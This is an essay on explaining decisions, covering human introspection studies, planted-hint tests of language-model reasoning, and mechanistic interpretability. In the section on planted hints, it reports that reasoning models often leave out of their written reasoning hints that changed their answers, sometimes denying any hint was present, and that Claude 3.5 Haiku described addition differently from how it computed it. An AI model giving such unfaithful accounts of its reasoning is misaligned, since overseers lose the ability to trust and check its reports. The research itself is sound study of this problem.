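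Lengthening an explanation from two lines to ten added about 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. The effects of length were significant in only one of the two versions. According to the paper's text, this was the food version, but the p-values in its table fit the medicine version. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed condition than to make a recommendation, and they got more of those questions wrong.

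None of the additions significantly reduced accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, and in pilot studies accuracy fell sharply when people had to hurry. The main analysis covers only 367 of the 900 people recruited, because most of the others failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already use such rules, though many of the others may have been rushing to get paid.

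People had much less trouble with ten lines of alien rules than with an eight-line formula for apartment prices. One likely reason is that they can scan a set of rules for the line that applies, whereas every line of the price formula contributes to the total. Rudin's lending rule, with its many separate grounds for refusal, differs from the 5,000-line card in the same way. We therefore can't determine from the number of lines alone when a list becomes too long to use.

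Lage and colleagues found, to their surprise, that people were slower when they had to look up a definition than when they read one long line. So if the bank gave the twelve-step factor on its card an invented name and defined it in an attachment, the card would look simpler but might take longer to use. Lage and colleagues don't know whether familiarity would change this, but a loan officer who used the name every day would presumably stop looking it up.

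More detail can also help. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Todd Kulesza and others, which found that complete explanations of a recommendation system were important for accurately understanding how it worked.

### Running a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to do a model's calculations themselves. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a scorecard that uses a formula to convert its total into a number between 0 and 1) and a very small neural network. The models had two to five inputs. For the scorecard and the network, people filled in a worksheet with a box for every multiplication and sum. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. People could see their earlier working but had no boxes for a fresh calculation.

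The answers were yes or no, in equal numbers, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had fully tried:

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Scorecard | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% for the network was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Some people may have failed because they got the original calculation wrong, but among those who ran the network correctly, only 61% also got the changed input right, compared with 72% for the scorecard and 83% for the tree. This supports Creel's objection that someone can follow every step of a calculation without understanding how the steps together produce the result.

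The scorecard was harder to use than the bank's short card, so its discouraging results may not apply to the bank's card. People using the scorecard had to multiply by negative decimals and then enter a formula with an exponent into a calculator or search engine. The bank's card needs only whole numbers and a comparison with zero.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performed. One of their example trees needs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another, so the length of a calculation can depend on the applicant as well as the model. Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, and with trees they also made more mistakes. Some spent over half an hour on a network. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model above about 100 operations. Søgaard's claim that size alone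 makes models opaque implies that a tree with as many operations would be just as hard. But the experiment included no tree or scorecard of that size, so the failures could be due to the number of operations or to something about networks.

### Understanding an explanation and trusting it

More recent experiments have varied whether the explanation is true. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted a model's output using scores that showed how much each input contributed. Their predictions got worse when the scores were moderately wrong, but making the scores even less accurate changed little. Even with completely correct scores, only some people predicted the output well. Everyone received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a bad one is worse than none. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a test in which each explanation matches the AI's prediction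 in 90% of cases, so a reader who follows it perfectly will still mispredict one case in ten.

Other researchers ask whether explanations make people trust a system. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a UCD Smurfit School press release on research with Trinity College Dublin, describes a study in which 859 UK adults imagined losing a court case decided with the help of AI. One group read about how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 after an explanation of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 after an explanation of its recommendation.

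The reported results concern trust, fairness, respect and the intention to appeal. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says these explanations "help people understand how AI works", but the results include no test of whether participants could predict another ruling or say what would have changed their own. Respect accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, so people may have responded largely to the court's willingness to explain itself.

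*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than proceedings before a human one. Giving the parties a hearing narrowed the gap, as did making the AI's decisions easier to interpret. A court can use these results, like the Dublin ones, to predict how people will receive an explanation, but not how much of it they will understand.

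More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Suppose the bank sends a clear account of its published card to the applicant who lost the loan because of her postcode. She might trust the bank more and be less likely to appeal, even though the account leaves out the penalty that would give her grounds for an appeal. It is also uncertain whether people react this way to decisions about their own lives. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evidence on AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them.

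People's stated trust in a model may not match how much they rely on it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-factor formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people whose eight-factor formula was hidden, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence. In medicine, according to Lage and colleagues, a 2015 study by Adrian Bussone and others found that overly detailed explanations increased trust in a clinical system but also led people to rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust.

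### Who is reading

The volunteers in the apartment, alien and worksheet experiments were mostly laypeople who worked online for a small payment, usually for well under an hour. None of these experiments tested anyone in the position of an auditor, who can put the bank's card into a spreadsheet that adds up 5,000 lines as easily as eight, and can spend weeks changing one input at a time to see what happens.

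The apartment study contains an informal example of experts using a formula. Although the model's formula seems to have distracted volunteers from its mistake, it helped the researchers predict that mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw how much the formula added for each bathroom, so they could invent an apartment that the model would overprice. They say this analysis would have been harder with a black box.

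AI agents can use explanations too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, agents used explanations to predict another model's outputs, and the best type of explanation raised their F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and missed cases) by up to 7.9 points. An explanation that helps an AI agent might still be too long for a borrower to use.

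These differences suggest that the opacity such experiments measure depends on both the system and the reader, including the reader's time and tools. In the fourth apartment experiment, the researchers removed much of the difficulty with a short warning, without changing the model or its formula. But the system matters too, since Lage and colleagues found similar patterns of difficulty for food and medicine and across their three tasks, and Slack and colleagues' participants did better with trees than with networks. Mann and colleagues may therefore be right that a deep network is more opaque than hand-coded rules for any reader. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare the same systems across laypeople, engineers and auditors.

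Predicting an output is also different from stating the reasons for it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* partly accounts for this by treating prediction as one component of understanding. The volunteers applied the alien rules correctly without being able to know the rationale for them, and a borrower could do the same with the credit score's residence rule. Conversely, subtotals could help the applicant with the 5,000-line card see why the bank refused her, even if she predicted exact scores badly. A more useful test for her would be to plant an error in her record and see whether the subtotals help her find it.

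## Studies of people and language models that do not name what moved them

Planting an error in a record tests whether a reader can find what affected a decision. Psychologists have long run a similar test on the people who make decisions. They vary one factor, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decisions shift. Then they ask people for their reasons and check whether anyone names the factor. A factor that shifts decisions but is missing from the reasons is an unadmitted factor. Researchers now test language models the same way.

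### What 200 switched answers can prove

Suppose researchers give a language model 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They then ask each question again with a note, such as "a colleague of mine thinks it's C", that names an option the model had not chosen. In 200 cases, the model switches to the option in the note. Language models often give different answers from one run to the next, so the researchers also repeat the questions without the note. They conclude that 20 of the 200 answers would have switched anyway. In 50 of the 200 cases, the model's explanation mentions the note.

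The notes account for 180 switches, but the explanations for 150 switched answers don't mention the note. All 20 accidental switches could be among these, so the notes caused at least 130 of the 150. Someone who picks one of these answers at random and attributes the switch to the note has at least an 87% chance of being right, but can't prove that the note caused that particular switch.

The rate at which the model discloses the note is also uncertain. The model mentioned the note in 50 of 200 switches, or 25%, but the note made a difference in only 180 of them. If all 50 mentions were in those 180 cases, the rate is 28%. If 20 were in the other 20 cases, where the answer would have switched anyway, the rate is 17%.

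### Stockings, detergent and a spilled cup of coffee

The best-known experiments of this kind are in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it might have mattered.

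In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task in which some of the pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. For example, students who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the average share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

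Half of those answers would have come up without the prompt. So the chance that the word pair made the difference for a student who said "Tide" was only about half, much lower than in the invented example. "My mother uses Tide" could also be true and relevant, since a student who had never heard of Tide could not have named it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their prompts may often have been necessary but not sufficient for an answer, and that people may have been right to think something else mattered more.

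When asked directly, about a third of the students said the word pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson compared the number who said this with the number the pairs had influenced, which they estimated by the same subtraction as in the invented example. The first number was between 0 and 244% of the second, depending on the word. At 244%, about three in five of the people who named the pair were wrong about themselves, even if everyone it influenced named it. Naming a real cause therefore doesn't show that someone knows it caused their own answer.

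People also named influences that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched in quiet. In an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, people had to get hold of two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach together. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. As a hint, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and people typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the real one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

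Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason judge which factors would plausibly cause such a decision, as they would if they were explaining someone else's, rather than remembering how they decided. People's reports are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether readers expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of the five facts had influenced each rating. Other people, without seeing the file, guessed how such facts would influence them. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0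 is none.

| Rating | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but outsiders could guess it just as well. For the other ratings, readers and outsiders made much the same mistakes. But each correlation is calculated from only five pairs of numbers, one for each fact. With so few pairs, unrelated numbers will more often than not produce a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, so the three low figures can't be told apart.

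### Did the shoppers really get it wrong?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, think the interviewers asked the shoppers about the wrong thing. The shoppers usually looked at the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the later pair unless it seems worse. Because the pairs are identical, she chooses the last one. She is then telling the truth when she says she chose by quality and denies choosing by position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who looks at apartments on four consecutive days and picks the one she saw on Thursday. It would be strange to conclude that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

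If every shopper had followed this rule and seen no difference between the pairs, all of them would have chosen the one on the far right, but some didn't. Even if the rule describes most of them correctly, position is still a factor in the sense used here, because moving a pair of stockings from one end of the table to the other would have changed how many people chose it. Quality would then be the shopper's motivating reason, and position would help explain her choice. Her account may be sincere and accurate as far as it goes, but nobody could use it to predict which pair people will choose after the interviewer rearranges the table.

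*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar objection to common readings of the stockings case. It argues that these readings expect people to report the psychological causes of their decision process, when introspection can only be expected to reveal the process itself. If that is right, the shoppers didn't fail at introspection, but anyone who needs to know the causes will have to look for them elsewhere.

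Smith and Miller (1978), who first made the argument about position, also objected that several of the original studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-application experiment and found clear evidence that readers had access to what had influenced them. Newell and Shanks cite later research in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers could. Nisbett and Wilson therefore seem to have gone too far in their boldest claim, that people know no more about the causes of their decisions than an outsider does.

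The critics' alternative account of the shoppers is compatible with a more modest claim, that people can sincerely leave out a factor that shifted their choices. It doesn't follow that people usually do this. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But most of the factors they expected to be influential had no effect, so they predicted influences no better than the people they studied.

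### Explaining a choice that someone didn't make

In the stockings study, investigators could show that position affected the group but not which shoppers it affected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to expose mistaken explanations in individuals. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it.

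Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they reported noticing afterwards were included. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to detect than swaps between similar ones, but people with unlimited time to choose noticed more often. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said interviews afterwards confirmed that participants had not simply been afraid to say something odd was going on.

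Participants explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some explanations could not have been true. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair, which only the woman in the swapped photograph had. Other explanations must have been based on the original photograph, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Many were too general to assign to either face.

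In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea. People tasted or smelled two samples, chose one, and then explained their choice while sampling what they thought was the same one again. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or the teas smelled of mango and Pernod, they detected no more than half.

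The dark-haired woman's hair cannot have been why someone chose a blonde, so the experimenters can show that one person's explanation of one choice is false, but they don't know why that person preferred the blonde. In the stockings experiment, the interviewers knew of a cause but could not prove that it had determined any one shopper's choice.

The swap also comes after the decision, so it doesn't show that people were ignorant of their reasons when they chose. They may have known them and lost track when they were shown the wrong photograph. The loan officer who has to explain to an applicant a refusal she read off a screen is in a comparable position. She could find two missed payments in the file and sincerely present them as the reason for a decision she didn't make.

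### Hints planted in language models

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before giving an answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts how prompts as simple as "Let's think step by step" greatly improved performance on complex problems. Researchers developed the technique mainly to get better answers, and whether the steps faithfully described how the model reached those answers was a separate question. The steps come before the answer, so they can't be made up afterward, as a shopper's explanation could be. But they can still omit something that affected the answer.

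In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early demonstration that features of a prompt can systematically shift a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length and stated their main finding in the title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes cases where a reasoning model's text stated that the question contained no hints, although the model had demonstrably used one.

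*Lie to Me* (2026) gives more recent figures for 12 reasoning models. The researchers counted 10,276 cases as influenced by a planted hint, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Related models also differed. The earlier DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in 68.3% and 56.3%.

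These figures depend on the method used to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. The researchers used Sonnet, another language model, as their main classifier and compared its results with those of a two-stage procedure. The table gives the rates for two versions of a model called OLMo and the average for all 12 models.

| Judge | OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | OLMo-3-7B-Think | Average of 12 models |
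|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 81.0% | 56.9% | 69.7% |
| Two-stage procedure | 71.9% | 80.2% | 82.6% |

The first OLMo model acknowledges hints much more often than the second according to Sonnet, but less often according to the two-stage procedure. Such tests are difficult partly because it isn't obvious what should count as acknowledgment. Suppose a model writes "the note says C, but I'll work it out myself", and then argues for C. It has mentioned the note but denied that the note mattered. A judge who looks for any mention would count this as disclosure, while a judge who looks for an admission of influence would not. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard the judge applied.

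The objection about the stockings also applies to these models. A hint might lead a model to examine option C first, find a good argument for it, and answer C. The written argument could describe the later steps accurately but omit the hint that started them. One could test this by deleting the hint, keeping the written argument, and seeing whether the model still answers C. If it does, the argument is enough to produce the answer. But a reader who sees only the argument still won't learn that a hint naming option B might have led to an equally fluent argument for B.

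Researchers can also study what caused a single answer from a language model, because they can ask it the same question again with no memory of the previous attempt, which they can't do with a shopper. Suppose a model chooses C in 90 out of 100 runs with the note and in 5 out of 100 without it. The note then made the difference in at least 85 of those 90 answers, so the chance that it did so in any one of them is at least 94%, even if the model's explanation leaves the note out. The remaining doubt comes from the randomness with which language models usually select words. If the researchers switch that off, a single rerun without the note shows whether the answer would have been different.

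So the 150 unmentioned switches in the invented example remain unproved only because the researchers compared totals. If they had access to the model and could control its randomness, they could check each of the 150. Even then, they would miss any case where the note produced an answer that the model would have given anyway. The Board had the same problem with the version of Mary who diagnoses apnea from either the symptoms or the eyebrows.

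### Comparing the weights people claim with the weights they use

An explanation either mentions a planted hint or omits it, but many decisions depend on several acknowledged factors, and people can be mistaken about how much each one counts. Psychologists study this with a method called *policy capturing*. An expert judges a long series of cases, each described by the same list of cues. Researchers then use regression, a statistical method, to find the weights that best reproduce those judgments when the weighted cues are added up. They compare these with the weights the expert reports using, for example by dividing 100 points among the cues.

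Suppose a loan officer judges 200 applications and then rates how much each factor influenced her, giving 40 points to missed payments, 40 to the debt ratio and 20 to years in the job. A regression on her judgments might instead give 75, 20 and 5. The researchers have in effect written a short scorecard that describes her judgments more accurately than she could.

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971 and found serious discrepancies between claimed and fitted weights in every study that allowed a comparison. According to Newell and Shanks, judges tended to overestimate how much they relied on minor cues and underestimate how much they relied on major ones, as the invented loan officer does. In a 1972 study, 13 stockbrokers evaluated stocks using eight cues, and the correlation between their claimed and fitted weights was only 0.34.

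Nisbett and Wilson read the same literature and were struck that almost all the studies found at least some agreement. They thought this might be because stockbrokers and clinical psychologists learn in training how much each factor should count. An expert who repeated what they were taught would then be partly right about their own decisions without any insight into them. To test this, Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking a stockbroker what weights a colleague uses. If that answer predicts the stockbroker's own decisions as well as the weights they report for themselves, the stockbroker has shown no special self-knowledge.

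Later studies found more insight when they asked people to recognise their weights. In one that Newell and Shanks describe, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as cholesterol-lowering ones, to 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 cues. Ten months later, the researchers showed each doctor 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including the doctor's own, and asked them to pick the three closest to how they decided. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They could apparently recognise weights that experts in other studies had trouble putting into numbers. But in two earlier studies that used this recognition test, the fitted weights predicted new judgments better than the weights the participant claimed to use, for almost every participant.

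Asking people sooner may also help. Most studies ask for one overall estimate after hundreds of cases. When researchers instead had people rate their reliance on each cue after every judgment, the ratings closely matched the fitted weights. In another study, researchers interviewed 19 flight instructors about how they made their judgments. For 12 of them, the rules drawn from the interviews predicted their judgments better than the fitted weights did.

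Fitted weights can themselves be misleading. Newell and Shanks describe a doctor who uses either excess weight or blood pressure to decide about hypertension, because the two usually go together in real patients. Researchers often construct cases in which they don't, to separate the cues' effects. The doctor still switches between them, and the regression assigns a moderate weight to both. If the doctor then says both are very important, this looks like poor self-knowledge, but it may describe the doctor's method better than the regression does. An expert might also compare a case with one they remember, or check cues in sequence and stop at the first decisive one. A weighted sum could match the results of either method fairly well without describing how the expert decides.

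### Training known weights into a model

With a language model, researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing the weights themselves. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained language models on many decisions made with randomly generated weights, then asked the models to report the weights. A model might, for example, learn to choose apartments as if ceiling height mattered four times as much as rent. Because the researchers know the intended weights in advance, they can compare the reports with something more reliable than a regression on an expert's judgments.

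Random weights also address Nisbett and Wilson's worry about textbook knowledge. There is no convention that ceiling height should matter four times as much as rent, so a model can't get the right answer by stating what a sensible buyer would want. Plunkett and colleagues found that models could report detailed, quantitative features of how they made their choices, and that further training in reporting made these reports substantially more accurate.

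This result is compatible with models omitting planted hints from their explanations. Plunkett and colleagues asked about particular attributes, while a model given a planted hint has to mention it unprompted. A model could be good at answering direct questions about what influenced it but poor at volunteering that information. It might also have learned a general description of the training examples while learning to imitate them. If so, it could report accurately without inspecting whatever produces its choices.

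The researchers also tested whether this training improved models' reports of their *native* weights, the ones that guide their choices without such fine-tuning. This is closer to what a bank's customers would want to know about a model that nobody had taught a known set of weights. But the researchers have no list of true native weights, so they have to infer them from the model's choices, as they would for a stockbroker. If the reported and inferred weights disagree, the error could be in either.

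### Factors nobody planted

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided beforehand which factors to look for. The stockings were an exception, because Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by accident, after trying without success to vary how the garments smelled. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, deliberately searched for factors that nobody had suggested, by applying an algorithm to judges' real decisions about whom to jail. Given only the pixels of defendants' mugshots, the algorithm accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in those decisions. If everything on record about defendants could predict 20% of the total variation, for example, the mugshots would account for up to 10% of the total.

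The researchers now had a black box that predicted judges' decisions, which were themselves hard to explain. To find out what the algorithm had detected, they generated artificial faces that varied in the predicted likelihood that a judge would detain the person. They showed these faces to people who knew nothing about the prediction and asked them to describe the differences. Their answers yielded two descriptions, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced". Both traits were correlated with judges' decisions even after the researchers controlled for demographic characteristics and facial traits that psychologists had already studied. Ludwig and Mullainathan say in the 2023 working-paper version that people, including experts, did not already know about these traits, even tacitly.

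If the traits do influence judges, nobody could have expected a judge to mention them. The algorithm and the volunteers turned a pattern in thousands of pixels into two factors that anyone can understand and test. But a correlation doesn't show that a judge would have decided differently if the defendant had looked better groomed. Grooming might go along with something else the judge noticed, such as how the defendant spoke, just as refusals might cluster in poor districts without any postcode penalty.

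A broad search also produces false leads. Suppose investigators test 5,000 traits that have no effect on a bank's decisions, using the common standard that lets through 1 irrelevant factor in 20. About 250 will appear to matter. If the investigators retest those 250 on new applicants, 12 or 13 will pass again by luck, and a third set of applicants will usually leave one or none. Investigators need new cases to check which findings are real, and then need to change the factor itself to check whether it is a cause.

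Disclosure rates from planted hints don't measure how often explanations leave out factors that researchers didn't plant. A model's explanations could mention 70% of planted hints but a much smaller share of the influences it picked up in training. A hint is usually a short piece of text that is easy to quote, while an unplanted factor might be a slight preference for the first option or a combination of words with no name. The rate could also be higher for some unplanted factors, such as a missed payment, which any explanation of a loan decision would be expected to cover. Researchers can't calculate the overall rate because they would need a complete list of the factors that affected the model, including those nobody has found.

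Once researchers suspect a particular factor, however, they can test it whether or not anyone planted it. A bank can rerun its program on an application with a different postcode. Nobody can rerun a judge's decision, but researchers could show different judges the same case file with either a well-groomed or a dishevelled photograph of the defendant, and compare how many chose detention. A difference would show that grooming affects judges, but it would not prove that better grooming would have kept a particular defendant out of jail.

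## What taking neural networks apart has shown

Rerunning the bank's program with a different postcode can show that the postcode matters, but not how the network uses it. It also tests only factors someone has already thought of. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* examine the inside of the network and work out what its parts do. If they fully succeeded, they could write out a network's factors much as the bank can write out its scorecard, though some of the factors might have no name in any human language.

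### A network that adds by turning

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small network that does modular addition. It adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and starts again at 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12. So 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those and failed on the others, but after about 10,000 rounds of training it got nearly all the others right too. It had therefore learned a general method, which nobody had programmed. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights:

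1. The network turns each number into a point on a circle. At what the researchers call frequency 14, each number lies 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°, beyond the one before. After complete turns cancel out, 100 lies at about 140° and 20 at about 172°.
2. It combines the two points into a point at the sum of their angles, here 312°. It does this by multiplying and adding the points' coordinates, according to rules from school trigonometry such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
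3. For every possible answer, it computes the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and 312°. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when there is no gap, as with 7, which also lies at 312°.
4. It does the same at four other frequencies (35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores, and picks the answer with the highest total.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lies only 3° from the right answer and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and this wrong one only about 1.4.

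Nanda and colleagues tested this account against the network's inner workings. Of the 512 units in the network's main layer, 433 closely followed a formula built from a single frequency. Replacing those units with their formulas didn't change the network's accuracy. The network did much worse when the researchers removed any of the five frequencies from its output, and slightly better when they removed everything except those five.

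A mechanism can be very strange and still be possible to put into words. Nobody would teach addition the way this network does it, but the explanation fits on half a page. The network's formulas are as far from everyday arithmetic as the formula in Günther and Kasirzadeh's dog detector was from ordinary beliefs about dogs. Still, mathematicians could say why the formulas work, and already had words for them, such as "rotation" and "frequency".

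### Other networks, other methods

Small changes to such a network can lead it to learn a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and varied how much the networks could use attention, the part that lets them multiply their inputs. With attention, a network tended to learn the method above, which the paper calls the Clock. Without attention, a typical network learned the Pizza, a method that also places the numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between the two points and works out which slice of the circle contains it.

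An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. The method fails for numbers opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three.

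Both methods can reach perfect accuracy, so someone who saw only the final answers couldn't tell them apart. The scores behind the answers differ. On one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores of a network trained without attention, and the Clock formula for only 75%.

Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues set a strict standard for circles, so some of the other networks may have come close to meeting it, but they left the analysis of those networks to future work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different-looking solutions are versions of a single abstract one. The circular solution is not limited to one kind of network, since *A Mechanistic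 Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar waves and the same trigonometric rules in a network that generates images of numbers.

Networks that multiply were a harder case. Earlier researchers broke the numbers inside them into waves, as they had for addition, and found that every frequency played a part. This suggested a less interpretable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the clutter came from the researchers' choice of waves, which suits addition but not multiplication. The network first converts multiplication into addition, and a small example modulo 7 shows how this is possible:

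| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to that power, modulo 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 5 by 6, we add their exponents, 5 and 3, to get 8. The row repeats after six entries, so 8 is the same as 2, and the entry under 2 is 2. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 5 × 6 is 30, which leaves 2 when divided by 7. Once researchers arrange the numbers by exponent instead of size, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be adding on a circle again. The network had looked tangled even to experts with full access to it, and reordering the numbers made it understandable without changing any weights.

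### Tracing steps in a language model

In all these cases, the researchers knew exactly what the right answers were and could describe them with an existing branch of mathematics. They have neither advantage with language models. Most units in a language model also respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because of *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has units and spreads each concept over many of them. To deal with this, researchers look for *features*, patterns of activity that they can treat as having a single meaning.

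In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, using tools that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had tested on a smaller, 18-layer model. They trained a replacement model to imitate the original with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They named each feature by reading passages in which it was active. For a particular prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer, dropped the weak links, and grouped similar features to get a diagram of the steps. Because the imitation is imperfect, they added *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference between the two models.

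The researchers gave the model the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The diagram led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Texas was therefore a factor in the answer, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The diagram also showed a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

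The model's account of its own arithmetic was less accurate. To add 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One adds the approximate sizes of the numbers and gets about 92. The other uses only the last digits and the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

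That is the method people learn at school, and it does give 95. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Planted hints can show that an explanation left something out, but in this case the researchers could also say roughly what a faithful explanation would have contained.

The researchers also found the last-digit feature active in unexpected places, such as when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the model in effect had to add 36 and 59 again. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected from a description of the feature based on one sum in a different task.

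Such clear results are a minority. Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The figure dates from March 2025 and applies to one model and one version of the method. When the diagrams don't show a mechanism, it can be hard to tell whether the model lacks it or the method missed it. For example, the researchers examined rhyming couplets that the model wrote. In about half, features for the rhyme word were active before the second line began, as if the model had planned it. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the tool may have had no feature for the planned word.

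The labels also simplify what the features respond to. One "Texas" feature was active mainly in text about Texan law and government, which has little to do with finding the state capital. The method also copies from the original model which earlier words it attends to, without explaining why. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model finds the opposite of "small", their diagrams could not show an important step because it took place through attention.

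### Networks with most of the connections removed

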